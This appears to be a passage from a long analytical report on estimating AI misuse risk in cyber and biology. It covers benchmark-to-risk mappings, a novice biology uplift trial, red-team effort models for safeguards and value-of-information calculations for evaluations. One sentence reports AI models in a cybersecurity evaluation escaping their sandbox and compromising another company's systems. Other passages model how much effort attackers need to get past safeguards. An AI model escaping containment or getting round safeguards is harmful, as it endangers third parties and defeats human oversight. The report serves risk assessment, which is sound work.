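SaferAI first tried its conversion on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group trying to develop and deploy malware inside a large company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to break into a small system. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each task, and for these five the times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI system could solve.

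The experts worked in two groups, and each revised their estimates after a discussion. Some left early and two turned out to have misread the question, which left five. The table shows the averages of their final estimates for the first four tasks, calculated from the published individual answers.

| Hardest task the AI system can solve | First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
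|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Across both groups, Murray and colleagues report a chance of 30–35% with the AI systems of early 2025 and 40–65% with a system that solves the whole benchmark. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a puzzle and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well. The groups agreed about what the system could do, so a more accurate score would not have narrowed their disagreement about what that meant. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come more from not knowing which measurements matter than from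 a lack of measurements.

The two groups' estimates for the hardest of these tasks differ by a factor of 1.8 on a single step, which is small compared with the other ranges in a cyber model. But an expert who doubts that puzzles resemble real attacks will doubt it at every step. If the two groups differed by the same factor at each of five steps, their estimates for the whole attack would differ 17-fold.

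The later cyber models extend the conversion to all factors. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them, for factors that involve breaking into live systems. They reduce each score to the hardest task the AI system can solve and assume it can also solve every easier one.

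For Cybench, they used a published result in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20. They assumed that these were the 20 easiest of the full 42 tasks. The 20th has a first solve time of 45 minutes. Among the tasks below that level for which they had estimates, the hardest took the fastest humans 43 minutes in the simulated experts' set and 11 minutes in the human experts' set. The system did not actually solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, since it solved about half of the tasks of medium difficulty and 14% of the hardest group.

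BountyBench has no difficulty measure, so Murray and colleagues ranked its 47 tasks with the help of a language model. The best system had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Had it failed the task ranked 41, the sum would have been 72, and they would have treated it as able to solve only the 11 easiest. The hardest of those with an estimate is the task ranked 3. The result on one task can therefore change the model's input a lot. The ranking is also inconsistent, because a task used in the human-based model is ranked 13th in the text and 16th in the table, and at 16th it would be too hard for the system under their rule.

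Even the best possible score moves the estimate by less than the width of its range. For ransomware against small firms, the middle of the simulated experts' range for the chance of success rises from about 2.4% with the AI systems of October 2025 to 4.8% with a system that solves both benchmarks. The top of each range is more than ten times the bottom.

Some factors have no suitable test. Neither benchmark measures social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet phishing by amateurs had the largest relative rise with the 2025 systems. The human experts also disagreed over whether a system good at coding would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that the two skills used to improve together but no longer do, because developers now train systems more heavily on technical tasks.

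### When a benchmark stops separating systems

Murray and colleagues looked for benchmarks that no AI system had come close to completing, and in October 2025 both of the benchmarks they chose met that criterion. One of them, Cybench, probably no longer does. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of it in May 2024, the leading systems of early 2025 solved about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55% that autumn, with 99% on the easy tasks. At the pace of 2025, scores would have reached 100% around the summer of 2026.

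BountyBench had more room for scores to rise, with a best recorded score of 12.5%. But its leaderboard was already missing the newest systems, and Halstead and Righetti report a dramatic improvement in AI exploit development during 2026, so the remaining room is probably much smaller now.

The hardest Cybench task in the SaferAI mapping ranks 38th of 42. The mapping gives the same probabilities for every system that can solve this task, so as systems improve further, the estimated risk stays level while the real risk may keep rising. The estimate is then at best a lower bound on the risk AI adds. The analyst can make it reflect further gains in capability only by choosing a harder benchmark and asking the experts to redo all their estimates.

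### The most that a perfect test could do

Suppose flawless testing revealed exactly how many biology PhDs are capable of an attack. The spread of expected deaths from that group would fall only from a factor of about 1,850 to about 780. The total log-width is 3.27, and the number of capable PhDs has a log-width of 1.52, so the square-root rule leaves √(3.27² − 1.52²) ≈ 2.89. This agrees with that number's 22% share of the log-variance.

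A laboratory trial would narrow the range less than this, because it provides evidence only about the laboratory success rate. The number of PhDs comes from education statistics, and the operational success rate depends on the police and supplier screening. The table applies the same rule to STEM graduates.

| What the analyst knows exactly | Spread for biology PhDs | Spread for STEM graduates |
|---|---|---|
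| Nothing | 1,850 | 2,900 |
| Laboratory success rate | 1,290 | 1,180 |
| Number of capable people | 780 | 780 |

Testing graduates narrows the range more than testing PhDs because graduates' laboratory success rate has a 40-fold range, compared with tenfold for PhDs. The last row is the same for both groups because the remaining inputs (the attempt rate, the chance of escalation and the number of deaths) are equally uncertain for both.

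### A real trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which has Righetti as one of its two senior authors, reports the largest trial of this kind so far. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

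The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks, which was four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the groups is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

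Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It estimates the effect of AI on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) For the three central tasks, the same model gives 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that AI helped somewhat but that eight weeks were too short for the help to lead to finished work.

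Righetti's scenario A supposes that AI raises graduates' success by ten percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference in the trial runs from about ten points worse with AI to seven points better. So the systems of mid-2025 probably did not meet the laboratory condition of scenario A, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn.

Suppose the trial result applies to everyone without a biology PhD, so that AI multiplies their laboratory success rate by 1.32, with the same interval. At Righetti's central values, the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year to about 0.17%, with a range of 0.14% to 0.20%. The increase is small because PhDs, whom the trial did not include, make three quarters of the capable attempts. If AI also multiplied PhDs' success rate by 1.32, the chance would be 0.20%, with a range of 0.11% to 0.36%. Hong and colleagues suspect that AI helps experts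 more than novices, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

All these ranges hold Righetti's other inputs fixed, and the 240-fold interval for total deaths would be as wide as before. The trial did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or avoiding the police, and it did not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. Its 6.6% success rate without AI is not comparable to Righetti's 1% for graduates, because the trial supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks.

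The result also becomes outdated quickly. The trial used models available from June to August 2025, with GPT-5 arriving in the last weeks, and companies have since released several newer generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. An analyst can treat the trial's age as another source of uncertainty. Suppose she is 90% sure that the uplift is multiplied by between one and three each year. The upper end of the trial's range is roughly three times the lower end on the day the trial ends, about 4.5 times after one year and 11 times after two. The middle of the range rises from about 1.3 to 2.2 and then to 3.8. On those assumptions, by the autumn of 2026 the trial was already more a starting point for estimating the uplift from current models than a measurement of it.

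### Why the ratio is better known than the level

The trial gives a ratio, which is useful in models that multiply a chain of factors. If AI changes only one group's laboratory success rate, the other factors cancel when the risk with AI is divided by the risk without it, as in the earlier comparison of biology PhDs.

The attempt rate and death toll cancel only if both calculations use the same values for them. In each draw of the simulation, the analyst should pick one value of each, calculate the risk with and without AI, and record the ratio. If she runs two separate simulations and divides their results, the uncertainty in those values enters twice instead of cancelling. For the PhDs in scenario A, the 90% interval for the ratio would then run from about 0.01 to 400, even though AI exactly doubles the risk.

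The cancelling is incomplete when groups are added together. In the table, graduates' chance of laboratory success rises from 1% to 11%, as in scenario A, and everyone else's stays at the baseline. The rows differ only in the attempt rate of biology PhDs, which AI does not affect.

| PhD attempt rate, per million per year | Capable attempts per year without AI | With AI | Ratio | Added attempts |
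|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0024 | 0.018 | 7.5 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.0077 | 0.023 | 3.0 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.076 | 1.3 | 0.016 |

The baseline varies 25-fold across the rows and the ratio sixfold, but the number of added attempts stays the same. The ratio is lowest where the baseline is highest, because newly capable graduates add relatively less when PhDs attack more often. However, the number of added attempts is proportional to the graduates' attempt rate, which has a hundredfold range.

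The ratio loses much of its advantage if AI also changes how many people try, which no laboratory trial can measure. In the middle row, the ratio is 3 if the graduates' attempt rate stays the same, about 5 if it doubles, as Righetti assumes, and about 25 if it rises elevenfold along with their success.

A ratio also has no meaning when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume does not happen today. Any attack would be an infinite increase, so the analyst has to estimate the absolute number. For scenarios with an established baseline, Murray and colleagues think their results are useful for setting priorities and judging the direction of change.

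### From safeguard tests to risk

Both published models leave out safeguards, and so did the trial. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to include them. A hypothetical developer has red-teamers try to get around the system's safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer then enters that effort into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the extra obstacle would dissuade people from misusing the system. Repeating the tests after release gives a running signal of risk. Murray and colleagues count this among the attempts to put numbers into safety cases.

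In an invented example, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic in scenario A. Suppose red-teamers need 30 hours on average to get past the safeguards, and attackers who give up have only their baseline ability. The remaining risk is then uncertain because it depends on how soon attackers give up.

| Half of the attackers give up after every | Share who persist for 30 hours | Chance of an epidemic per year |
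|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 20 hours | 35% | 0.47% |
| 100 hours | 81% | 0.88% |

The 30 hours are a measurement, which the developer can improve by hiring more red-teamers, but the patience of someone who wants to cause an epidemic is a guess, like the attempt rate. In the middle row, strengthening the safeguards until they take 60 hours to defeat would lower the chance to 0.26%. In the top row it would make almost no difference, because hardly anyone persists as it is. The model also assumes that attackers have no other way to get the same help. If someone can remove the safeguards from an equally capable open-weight system (one whose parameters anyone can download), the effort needed to defeat the company's safeguards hardly matters.

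### What quiet years say about attempts

Evaluations do not narrow the range for the attempt rate, but the historical record provides some information about it. Murray and colleagues note that data for checking AI risk models are generally scarce, but that biological weapons are an exception because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk.

Righetti's figures imply 19,500 capable biology PhDs. At the top of his range, where 3 per million of them try each year, there would be about 1.2 capable attempts in twenty years, and the chance of seeing none would be 31%. That chance would be 89% at his central rate of 0.3 per million and 99% at 0.03. Twenty years without a capable attempt would therefore cut the odds of the highest rate by about two-thirds and leave the lower rates almost as plausible as before. Updating on such a record would narrow his range from 0.03–3 per million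 to roughly 0.03–1.5.

That reduces the spread of expected deaths from 1,850 to about 1,300, as much as a perfect laboratory test of PhDs would. But the calculation assumes that the record misses no attempts and that the number of capable people stayed constant. The public record misses some plots, and fewer people had the skills twenty years ago. Knowing only that no *epidemic* occurred is much weaker evidence, as with the ten and fifty quiet years considered earlier. The record also comes from a time when AI could not help, so it limits the baseline attempt rate but not how far AI might raise it.

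### A tractable lever or the wrong end of the chain

Some biosecurity specialists want more evaluation despite these limits. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that US policy should require independent biological evaluations of any AI model the government buys or deploys, and should protect developers from liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. Access for outside evaluators now varies by developer, and companies often set the scope of the tests and are not required to act on the findings.

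The arithmetic partly supports this view. Evaluations can be repeated quickly, unlike intelligence work on terrorists' intentions, and they measure the parameters that a new AI system is most likely to change. Uncertainty about the attempt rate accounts for more of the range's width, but much of that uncertainty cancels out in a comparison of how dangerous two systems are.

Critics reply that a test of one link can mislead people about the whole chain. Peppin and colleagues had objected that studies stopped at information and planning. The trial of novices partly answers them because it measured hands-on work. It also partly supports them, because models that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) add that uncertain biological data, differences between environments and the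 role of hands-on knowledge make it hard to quantify uplift or even set a credible baseline.

SaferAI's response is to improve the tests. Murray and colleagues write that building more security puzzles will not help, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials, and combinations of methods with independent weaknesses. This seems right for laboratory work and common cybercrime, but trials cannot replace expert judgement everywhere. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of state agencies spying on a defence contractor, and that a trial measures only systems that already exist. A benchmark mapping can give an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet, which is a reason to keep one despite the wide uncertainty in the mapping.

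The critics' case is stronger when the question is about the absolute level of harm. Righetti concludes that scenario A would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which he gives as $100 billion. His median for the added loss is also about $100 billion, so roughly half of the plausible values fall below that threshold. A flawless test of laboratory skill would leave most of that range, because the attempt rate and the death toll do not cancel when harm is compared with a fixed sum.

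## Whether another evaluation is worth its cost

An evaluation is worth paying for only if its result could change what someone does, however much it narrows the range of risk estimates. Even a test that barely narrows the range is valuable if its result would settle whether to buy an expensive safeguard.

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, illustrate this with a policy that would halve air pollution from transport. Their model predicts that the policy would prevent about 375 strokes a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 800. Suppose the authorities will adopt it only if it prevents more than 500, so on current evidence they turn it down. They would gain nothing from a study showing that the true number is 300, because their decision would stay the same. If the study showed 700 instead, they would adopt the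 policy and prevent 200 more strokes a year than the minimum they require.

### Perfect, partial and sample information

Suppose an analyst must choose between actions, such as installing a safeguard or doing nothing. An action's net benefit, B, is the harm it prevents minus its cost, and it depends on parameters she does not know. E is the average over her uncertainty about those parameters, and max is the largest value across the actions.

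The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what she would gain on average by learning every parameter before choosing:

EVPI = E[max B] − max E[B]

In the first term, she learns the truth and picks the best action for it, while in the second she picks the single action that is best on average.

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one parameter, X, exactly:

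EVPPI = E[max E[B | X]] − max E[B]

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from a particular study, which gives her imperfect data:

EVSI = E[max E[B | data]] − max E[B]

Subtracting the study's cost from the EVSI gives the expected net benefit of sampling, and the study is worth running if this is positive. A study of one parameter can't be worth more than knowing that parameter exactly, which in turn can't be worth more than knowing every parameter exactly (the EVPI). The analyst can therefore calculate the EVPI first and stop if it is below the cost of the cheapest study. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* sets out a similar sequence for medical research, in which the result of each step affects whether the next is worth taking.

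*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints Howard's 1966 paper, which calculates the value of information for a company bidding on a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which earns an average profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost exactly would add only 1/96 to this, while knowing the rivals' bid would add 27/96.

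The rivals' bid has a range only twice as wide as the company's own cost, but the company can act on it directly, by bidding just under it or staying out. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. Howard also notes that these values are upper limits on what any real investigation is worth, so the company should not hire cost accountants unless they charge much less than 1/96.

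An analyst can estimate all three measures from one Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw values for the parameters many times, and calculate B for every action in each draw.
2. For the EVPI, take the best action's B in each draw and average these values. Then subtract the average B of the action that is best overall.
3. For the EVPPI, plot each action's B against X across the draws and fit a smooth curve, which estimates E[B | X]. Take the highest curve at each draw's value of X, average these heights, and subtract the same amount as in step 2.
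4. For the EVSI, simulate the data that the study would produce in each draw, such as the number of successes among 100 participants. Then fit the curves to the simulated result instead of X.

Jackson and colleagues use this method because running one simulation inside another would take too many runs. They offer free software for it. They needed more than 5,000 draws when learning several parameters together, and a misuse model would probably need far more, because a few extreme draws can distort the fitted curves.

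The same paper connects these measures to sensitivity analysis. If the analyst only has to decide which number to publish, and her loss is the squared error, the EVPPI is the expected reduction in variance. Dividing it by the total variance gives the first-order Sobol index. The index is therefore the right guide for someone who wants an accurate estimate, but not necessarily for someone deciding whether to buy a safeguard.

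### A safeguard for the biology PhDs

Suppose a government could pay C a year for a safeguard that prevents all the harm caused by biology PhDs. The median harm from this group is about 690 deaths a year, but the mean is about 9,400, or $82 billion at Righetti's value per life.

If C is below $82 billion, the government buys the safeguard on current evidence. Learning a parameter changes its estimate of expected harm to a new value, M. If M is below C, the government skips the safeguard and saves C − M. Otherwise it gains nothing. The value of the information is the average saving over all possible values of M. If C is above $82 billion, the government doesn't buy the safeguard on current evidence, and it gains only when M exceeds C.

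For a lognormal parameter, this average has a closed form. Let σ be the standard deviation of the parameter's natural logarithm (0.70 times its log-width), and let r be the larger of C and the expected harm divided by the smaller. As a share of the smaller amount, the value is

Φ(d) − r × Φ(d − σ), where d = σ/2 − ln(r)/σ

and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The attempt rate has σ = 1.4. If C equals the expected harm, r is 1 and d is 0.70, so the value is 0.758 − 0.242, or 52% of the harm.

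The table gives the value of knowing each parameter exactly, as a percentage of C.

| Known exactly | C equals expected harm | C is a third of it | C is a tenth | C is a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escalation | 17% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Laboratory success rate | 27% | 2.9% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Number of capable PhDs | 40% | 13% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| Attempt rate | 52% | 26% | 7.7% | 0.15% |
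| Everything | 75% | 59% | 40% | 11% |

The values for deaths in an epidemic would be the same as those for the attempt rate, but much of the range in deaths comes from chance, which no study could remove. The last row is too high for the same reason.

The values are largest when C equals the expected harm, because adopting the safeguard and going without it are then equally good in expectation. As C falls, the safeguard becomes so cheap that hardly any finding could make the government regret adopting it. The same percentages apply when C is above the expected harm. If the safeguard cost ten times the expected harm, knowing the attempt rate would be worth 7.7% of that harm.

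Knowing the laboratory success rate exactly would narrow the range of expected deaths only slightly, but it would be worth $22 billion a year if the safeguard's cost, C, equals the expected harm. Knowing the attempt rate would narrow the range far more, but it would be worth about $500 if the safeguard costs $100 million a year.

The parameters rank the same in every column, but the gaps between them vary. The attempt rate is worth 1.3 times as much as the number of capable PhDs when C equals the expected harm, and almost five times as much when C is a tenth of it. The parameters' separate values also do not sum to their joint value. When C equals the expected harm, the separate values of the four parameters total 161% of C, but together the parameters are worth only 75%, because any one of them may be enough to settle the decision. When C is a tenth of the expected harm, the separate values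 total 17% and the joint value is 40%, because it usually takes several surprises at once to change the government's mind. In that case, a funder who judged studies one at a time would reject some that were worth running as a set.

### When the question is what AI adds

The safeguards that AI companies consider would remove only the harm that AI adds. In Righetti's scenario A, AI doubles the harm from biology PhDs, so it adds an expected $82 billion a year. Suppose a safeguard costs $8.2 billion a year, and a government thinks a new system is equally likely to do this or to give PhDs no help. The expected added harm is $41 billion a year, so the government installs the safeguard. Learning for certain whether the system helps would let the government skip the safeguard if it doesn't, for an expected saving of $4.1 billion a year.

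The result of a real trial is less certain. Suppose a trial of PhDs were as weak as the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, with a 36% chance of detecting help and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it found no effect, the chance that the system helps would fall only from 50% to 40%. The expected added harm would still be $33 billion. The government would keep the safeguard whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worth nothing as a yes-or-no test.

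A trial that detected real help 95% of the time would be worth about $2.1 billion a year, because a negative result would cut the chance that the system helps to 5%, and the safeguard would then no longer be worth its cost. The trial's value falls to zero if it detects less than about 89% of real effects.

The government could get more out of the weaker trial by looking at the size of the measured difference instead of whether it was statistically significant. If the group with AI did clearly worse than the group without it, the AI would be unlikely enough to help that the government could skip the safeguard. Used this way, the weaker trial would be worth about $0.6 billion.

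If the safeguard cost $100 million, the trial result would not change the government's decision. Even after a negative result from the better trial, the expected added harm would be $4.1 billion, so the government would still install the safeguard.

The chance of detecting real help from an AI system depends on evaluators' access as well as the number of participants. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often get limited access to the system, limited information and little time. Better access could be the cheapest way to make a worthless test valuable.

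### Comparing four sources of evidence

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no calculation of this kind for an AI evaluation. Murray and colleagues write that risk models can show which uncertainties are largest and where more evaluations would have the greatest impact, but they do not calculate what any evaluation would be worth.

| Evidence | What it could settle | How fast it ages | What it takes |
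|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Whether AI raises laboratory success | About a year, as new systems replace the tested ones | 153 people over eight weeks, in the trial by Hong and colleagues |
| Benchmark | Whether a system lacks a skill that attackers need | Until most systems pass | Little per system, once the benchmark exists |
| Intelligence on intent | The attempt rate | Years, apart from sudden waves of terrorism | Agents, analysts and secrecy |
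| Incident reporting | How often people attack, and by what route | Slowly, as long as reports keep coming | Staff time at companies and police forces |

The uplift trial by Hong and colleagues scheduled about 24,000 participant-hours. If I guess that each hour cost $100 in wages, supervision and materials, the trial would cost $2.4 million, far less than the $2.1 billion that a good test of uplift is worth in the example. But if the same money went into measuring how many PhDs succeed without AI, and C were a tenth of the expected harm, even a perfect answer would be worth only about $2.3 million a year.

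A benchmark is most useful as a filter. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Righetti argues that a system that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems would help an attacker, and that a benchmark passes all 20 of them along with 50 of the harmless systems. The 30 that fail can skip the trial, which saves $72 million, or an average of $720,000 for each of the 100 systems. Once nearly every system passes, as on Cybench, the benchmark filters out almost nothing and has little value for this purpose.

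The filter also depends on testers bringing out everything the system can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

**Intelligence and incident reports.** Oldham's *A Value for Information* proposes a method for answering questions such as whether it is worth more to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or of Soviet missile interceptors. The same reasoning applies to intent. If intelligence or incident reports narrowed the estimated attempt rate for biology PhDs from a hundredfold range to a tenfold one, and C were a tenth of the expected harm, the information would be worth about 3.7% of C, or $300 million a year. That is about half the value of knowing the rate exactly. Because the rate changes slowly, the same finding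 could inform decisions for several years.

The most valuable thing to learn at this price is whether known virus designs could cause an epidemic. Righetti puts the chance at 40%. If they could not, and no other design existed, the harm would be zero and the government could skip the safeguard, so knowing the answer would be worth 60% of C, or $4.9 billion a year. But an attacker could use the answer too, which is why Righetti does not discuss specific viruses. The formulas above count only the defender's gain, so they would justify research even if it made everyone less safe.

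### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that someone will act on the result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists decisions that companies tie to evaluations, such as adding safeguards or halting deployment or development. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, describes "if-then commitments", in which developers agree to take specific actions if their systems reach certain capabilities. Under such a commitment, a test is worth most when the system is close to one of those capability thresholds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that developers may override accurate results in favour of other priorities. If there is an even chance that they ignore the result of the trial valued at $2.1 billion, the trial is worth half as much.

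Any error in the model carries over to the value of information calculated from it. If the analyst excludes epidemics with more than 10 million deaths, the expected harm falls from $82 billion to about $52 billion. For a safeguard that costs $82 billion, the value of knowing the attempt rate falls from $42 billion to $21 billion.

Moderate changes to the attempt rate matter even more when the safeguard is cheap. For a safeguard that costs $8.2 billion, knowing the rate exactly is worth about $630 million a year under Righetti's range. That value would fall to $130 million if the whole range were three times higher, and rise to $2 billion if it were three times lower. A disagreement of this size is realistic, since the superforecasters who reviewed his model gave STEM graduates rates about three times his.

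Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends calculating the value of information under every probability model that the evidence allows and reporting the lowest and highest results. For perfect information, the lowest value always comes from one of the candidate models, but the highest may come from a weighted average of them, because an analyst who uses the average has more to learn. He also shows that the value depends on the rule used to choose an action when the models disagree.

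A value-of-information calculation also cannot estimate the value of discovering something the model omits. If the model gives unlisted routes of attack a probability of zero, the calculation assigns no value to a red team that looks for them, although that red team may be the best use of the money.

One result can inform many decisions. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions*, a Dutch study of programmes to reduce juvenile delinquency, estimated that perfect information was worth €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million across the 3,820 who were eligible. Likewise, every AI company and government could use a better estimate of the attempt rate. A single company would count only its own share of the benefit and spend too little on the estimate, which is a reason for governments to pay for it.

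The company may also bear only a small part of the harm. Suppose it expects to pay a hundredth of the $82 billion in fines and lawsuits, and a safeguard costs the same $0.82 billion. The company would then do about equally well with or without the safeguard, while society would clearly benefit from it. Knowing the attempt rate is therefore worth about $420 million a year to the company but only about $1.2 million to society.

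The study could even do harm. There is a 76% chance that the company would learn that the rate is low enough to drop the safeguard. Society would then bear an average of $20 billion a year in extra harm, while the company saved $0.6 billion. If the company had planned to go without the safeguard, the same study would prevent an average of $62 billion in harm, because there is a 24% chance that the result would persuade the company to install the safeguard. An outside body that requires evaluations should therefore first find out what the developer would do without one.

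Waiting for a result also has a cost. If the government in the uplift example left the system unprotected during an eight-week trial, the expected harm would be $6.3 billion, three times what the better trial is worth in a year. The government should install the safeguard first and remove it if the trial finds no effect. This is not possible once a developer has released a system that anyone can download.

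Developers cannot test continuously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual solution, a safety buffer, in which tests are designed to trigger a warning some months, or some amount of computing power, before the system reaches the real threshold. Tests inexpensive enough to run often allow a smaller buffer, and estimates of their value should include this benefit.

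Finally, an evaluation can cause damage. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The expected cost of such accidents is part of the cost of an evaluation, as are the participants' wages.

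## Deciding and reporting with a very wide range

Many decisions cannot wait for better evidence, so someone has to choose with the range as it stands. In Righetti's scenario A, where AI helps with laboratory work and attack planning, the median is 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000. If the total is lognormal, its mean is about four times the median, or 58,000. (The published median lies slightly below the middle of the interval on a log scale. A lognormal therefore fits only roughly, and the probabilities in this section are approximate.)

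### The same range under different rules

Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that would prevent all of these deaths. This slightly overstates what a safeguard on AI could achieve, since about 2,000 of the 14,000 deaths would be expected even without AI. The table shows the most the government would pay under four decision rules, using Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life.

| Decision rule | Expected deaths it uses | Highest acceptable cost per year |
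|---|---|---|
| Median | 14,000 | $123 billion |
| Mean | 58,000 | $505 billion |
| Minimax regret | 1,200 and 305,000 | $1.3 trillion |
| 95th percentile | 305,000 | $2.7 trillion |

If the safeguard costs $300 billion a year, the government refuses it under the first rule and buys it under the other three.

The median hardly changes when analysts revise their guesses about the deadliest epidemics, but it does not reflect how bad the upper half of the range is. If the simulation treats the existence of a suitable virus design as a yes-or-no question, the median is zero, and a government that relied on it would pay nothing, however deadly an epidemic could be.

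A government that uses the mean gets the largest benefit for its money on average over many such decisions. But about half of the 58,000 comes from the top 5% of draws, where the evidence is weakest.

Using the 95th percentile means buying a safeguard whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the harm exceeds the safeguard's cost. That makes sense if failing to prevent a harm is 19 times as bad as buying an unnecessary safeguard, because the expected losses are then equal at a 5% chance (19 × 5% = 1 × 95%). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat this balance between missed harms and false alarms as a value judgement that anyone setting a limit on risk has to make. A drawback of high percentiles is that if two threats have the same median, the less studied one gets more money because its range is wider.

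Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. If the government buys the $300 billion safeguard and the harm is at the low end of the range, its regret is about $290 billion. If it does not buy the safeguard and the harm is at the high end, its regret is about $2.4 trillion. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is buying the safeguard.

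This rule needs no probabilities, which may appeal to people who doubt that an attacker's decision has a probability. But it uses only the two ends of the range, and the analyst chooses them. Replacing the 90% interval with a 98% interval would at least double the highest acceptable cost.

The government could instead set a limit on harm and a maximum chance of exceeding it. There is about a 13% chance that expected deaths in scenario A exceed 100,000 a year, so a government that tolerates a 10% chance would adopt the safeguard and one that tolerates 20% would not. This rule is easy to explain and avoids putting a price on life. But it treats 100,001 deaths the same as 10 million, and it gives the same answer whether the safeguard costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

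### An option that does acceptably everywhere

A middle option can make the choice of rule matter less. Suppose a targeted safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, costs $20 billion a year and prevents 80% of the harm, while withholding the AI system from release costs $300 billion a year and prevents all of it. These costs are invented. The table shows the sum of each option's cost and the remaining harm, in billions of dollars a year.

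| Option | Harm at the low end | Harm at the median | Harm at the mean | Harm at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 11 | 123 | 505 | 2,670 |
| Targeted safeguard | 22 | 45 | 121 | 554 |
| Withholding the system | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The targeted safeguard is the best option at the median and the mean. It also has the smallest maximum regret, $254 billion, compared with $290 billion for withholding the system. At the low end, it costs about $12 billion more than doing nothing. Only a government that decides by the 95th percentile would withhold the system.

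Righetti reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation. He writes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards to seat belts, which made cars safer without a ban on cars.

The result depends on how well the safeguard works, which is uncertain. Minimax regret would favour withholding the system if the safeguard prevented less than about 79% of the harm. A government that uses the mean would withhold it only below about 45%. Even at 80%, the targeted safeguard would leave 61,000 expected deaths a year at the high end of the range, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

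### Limits from other industries

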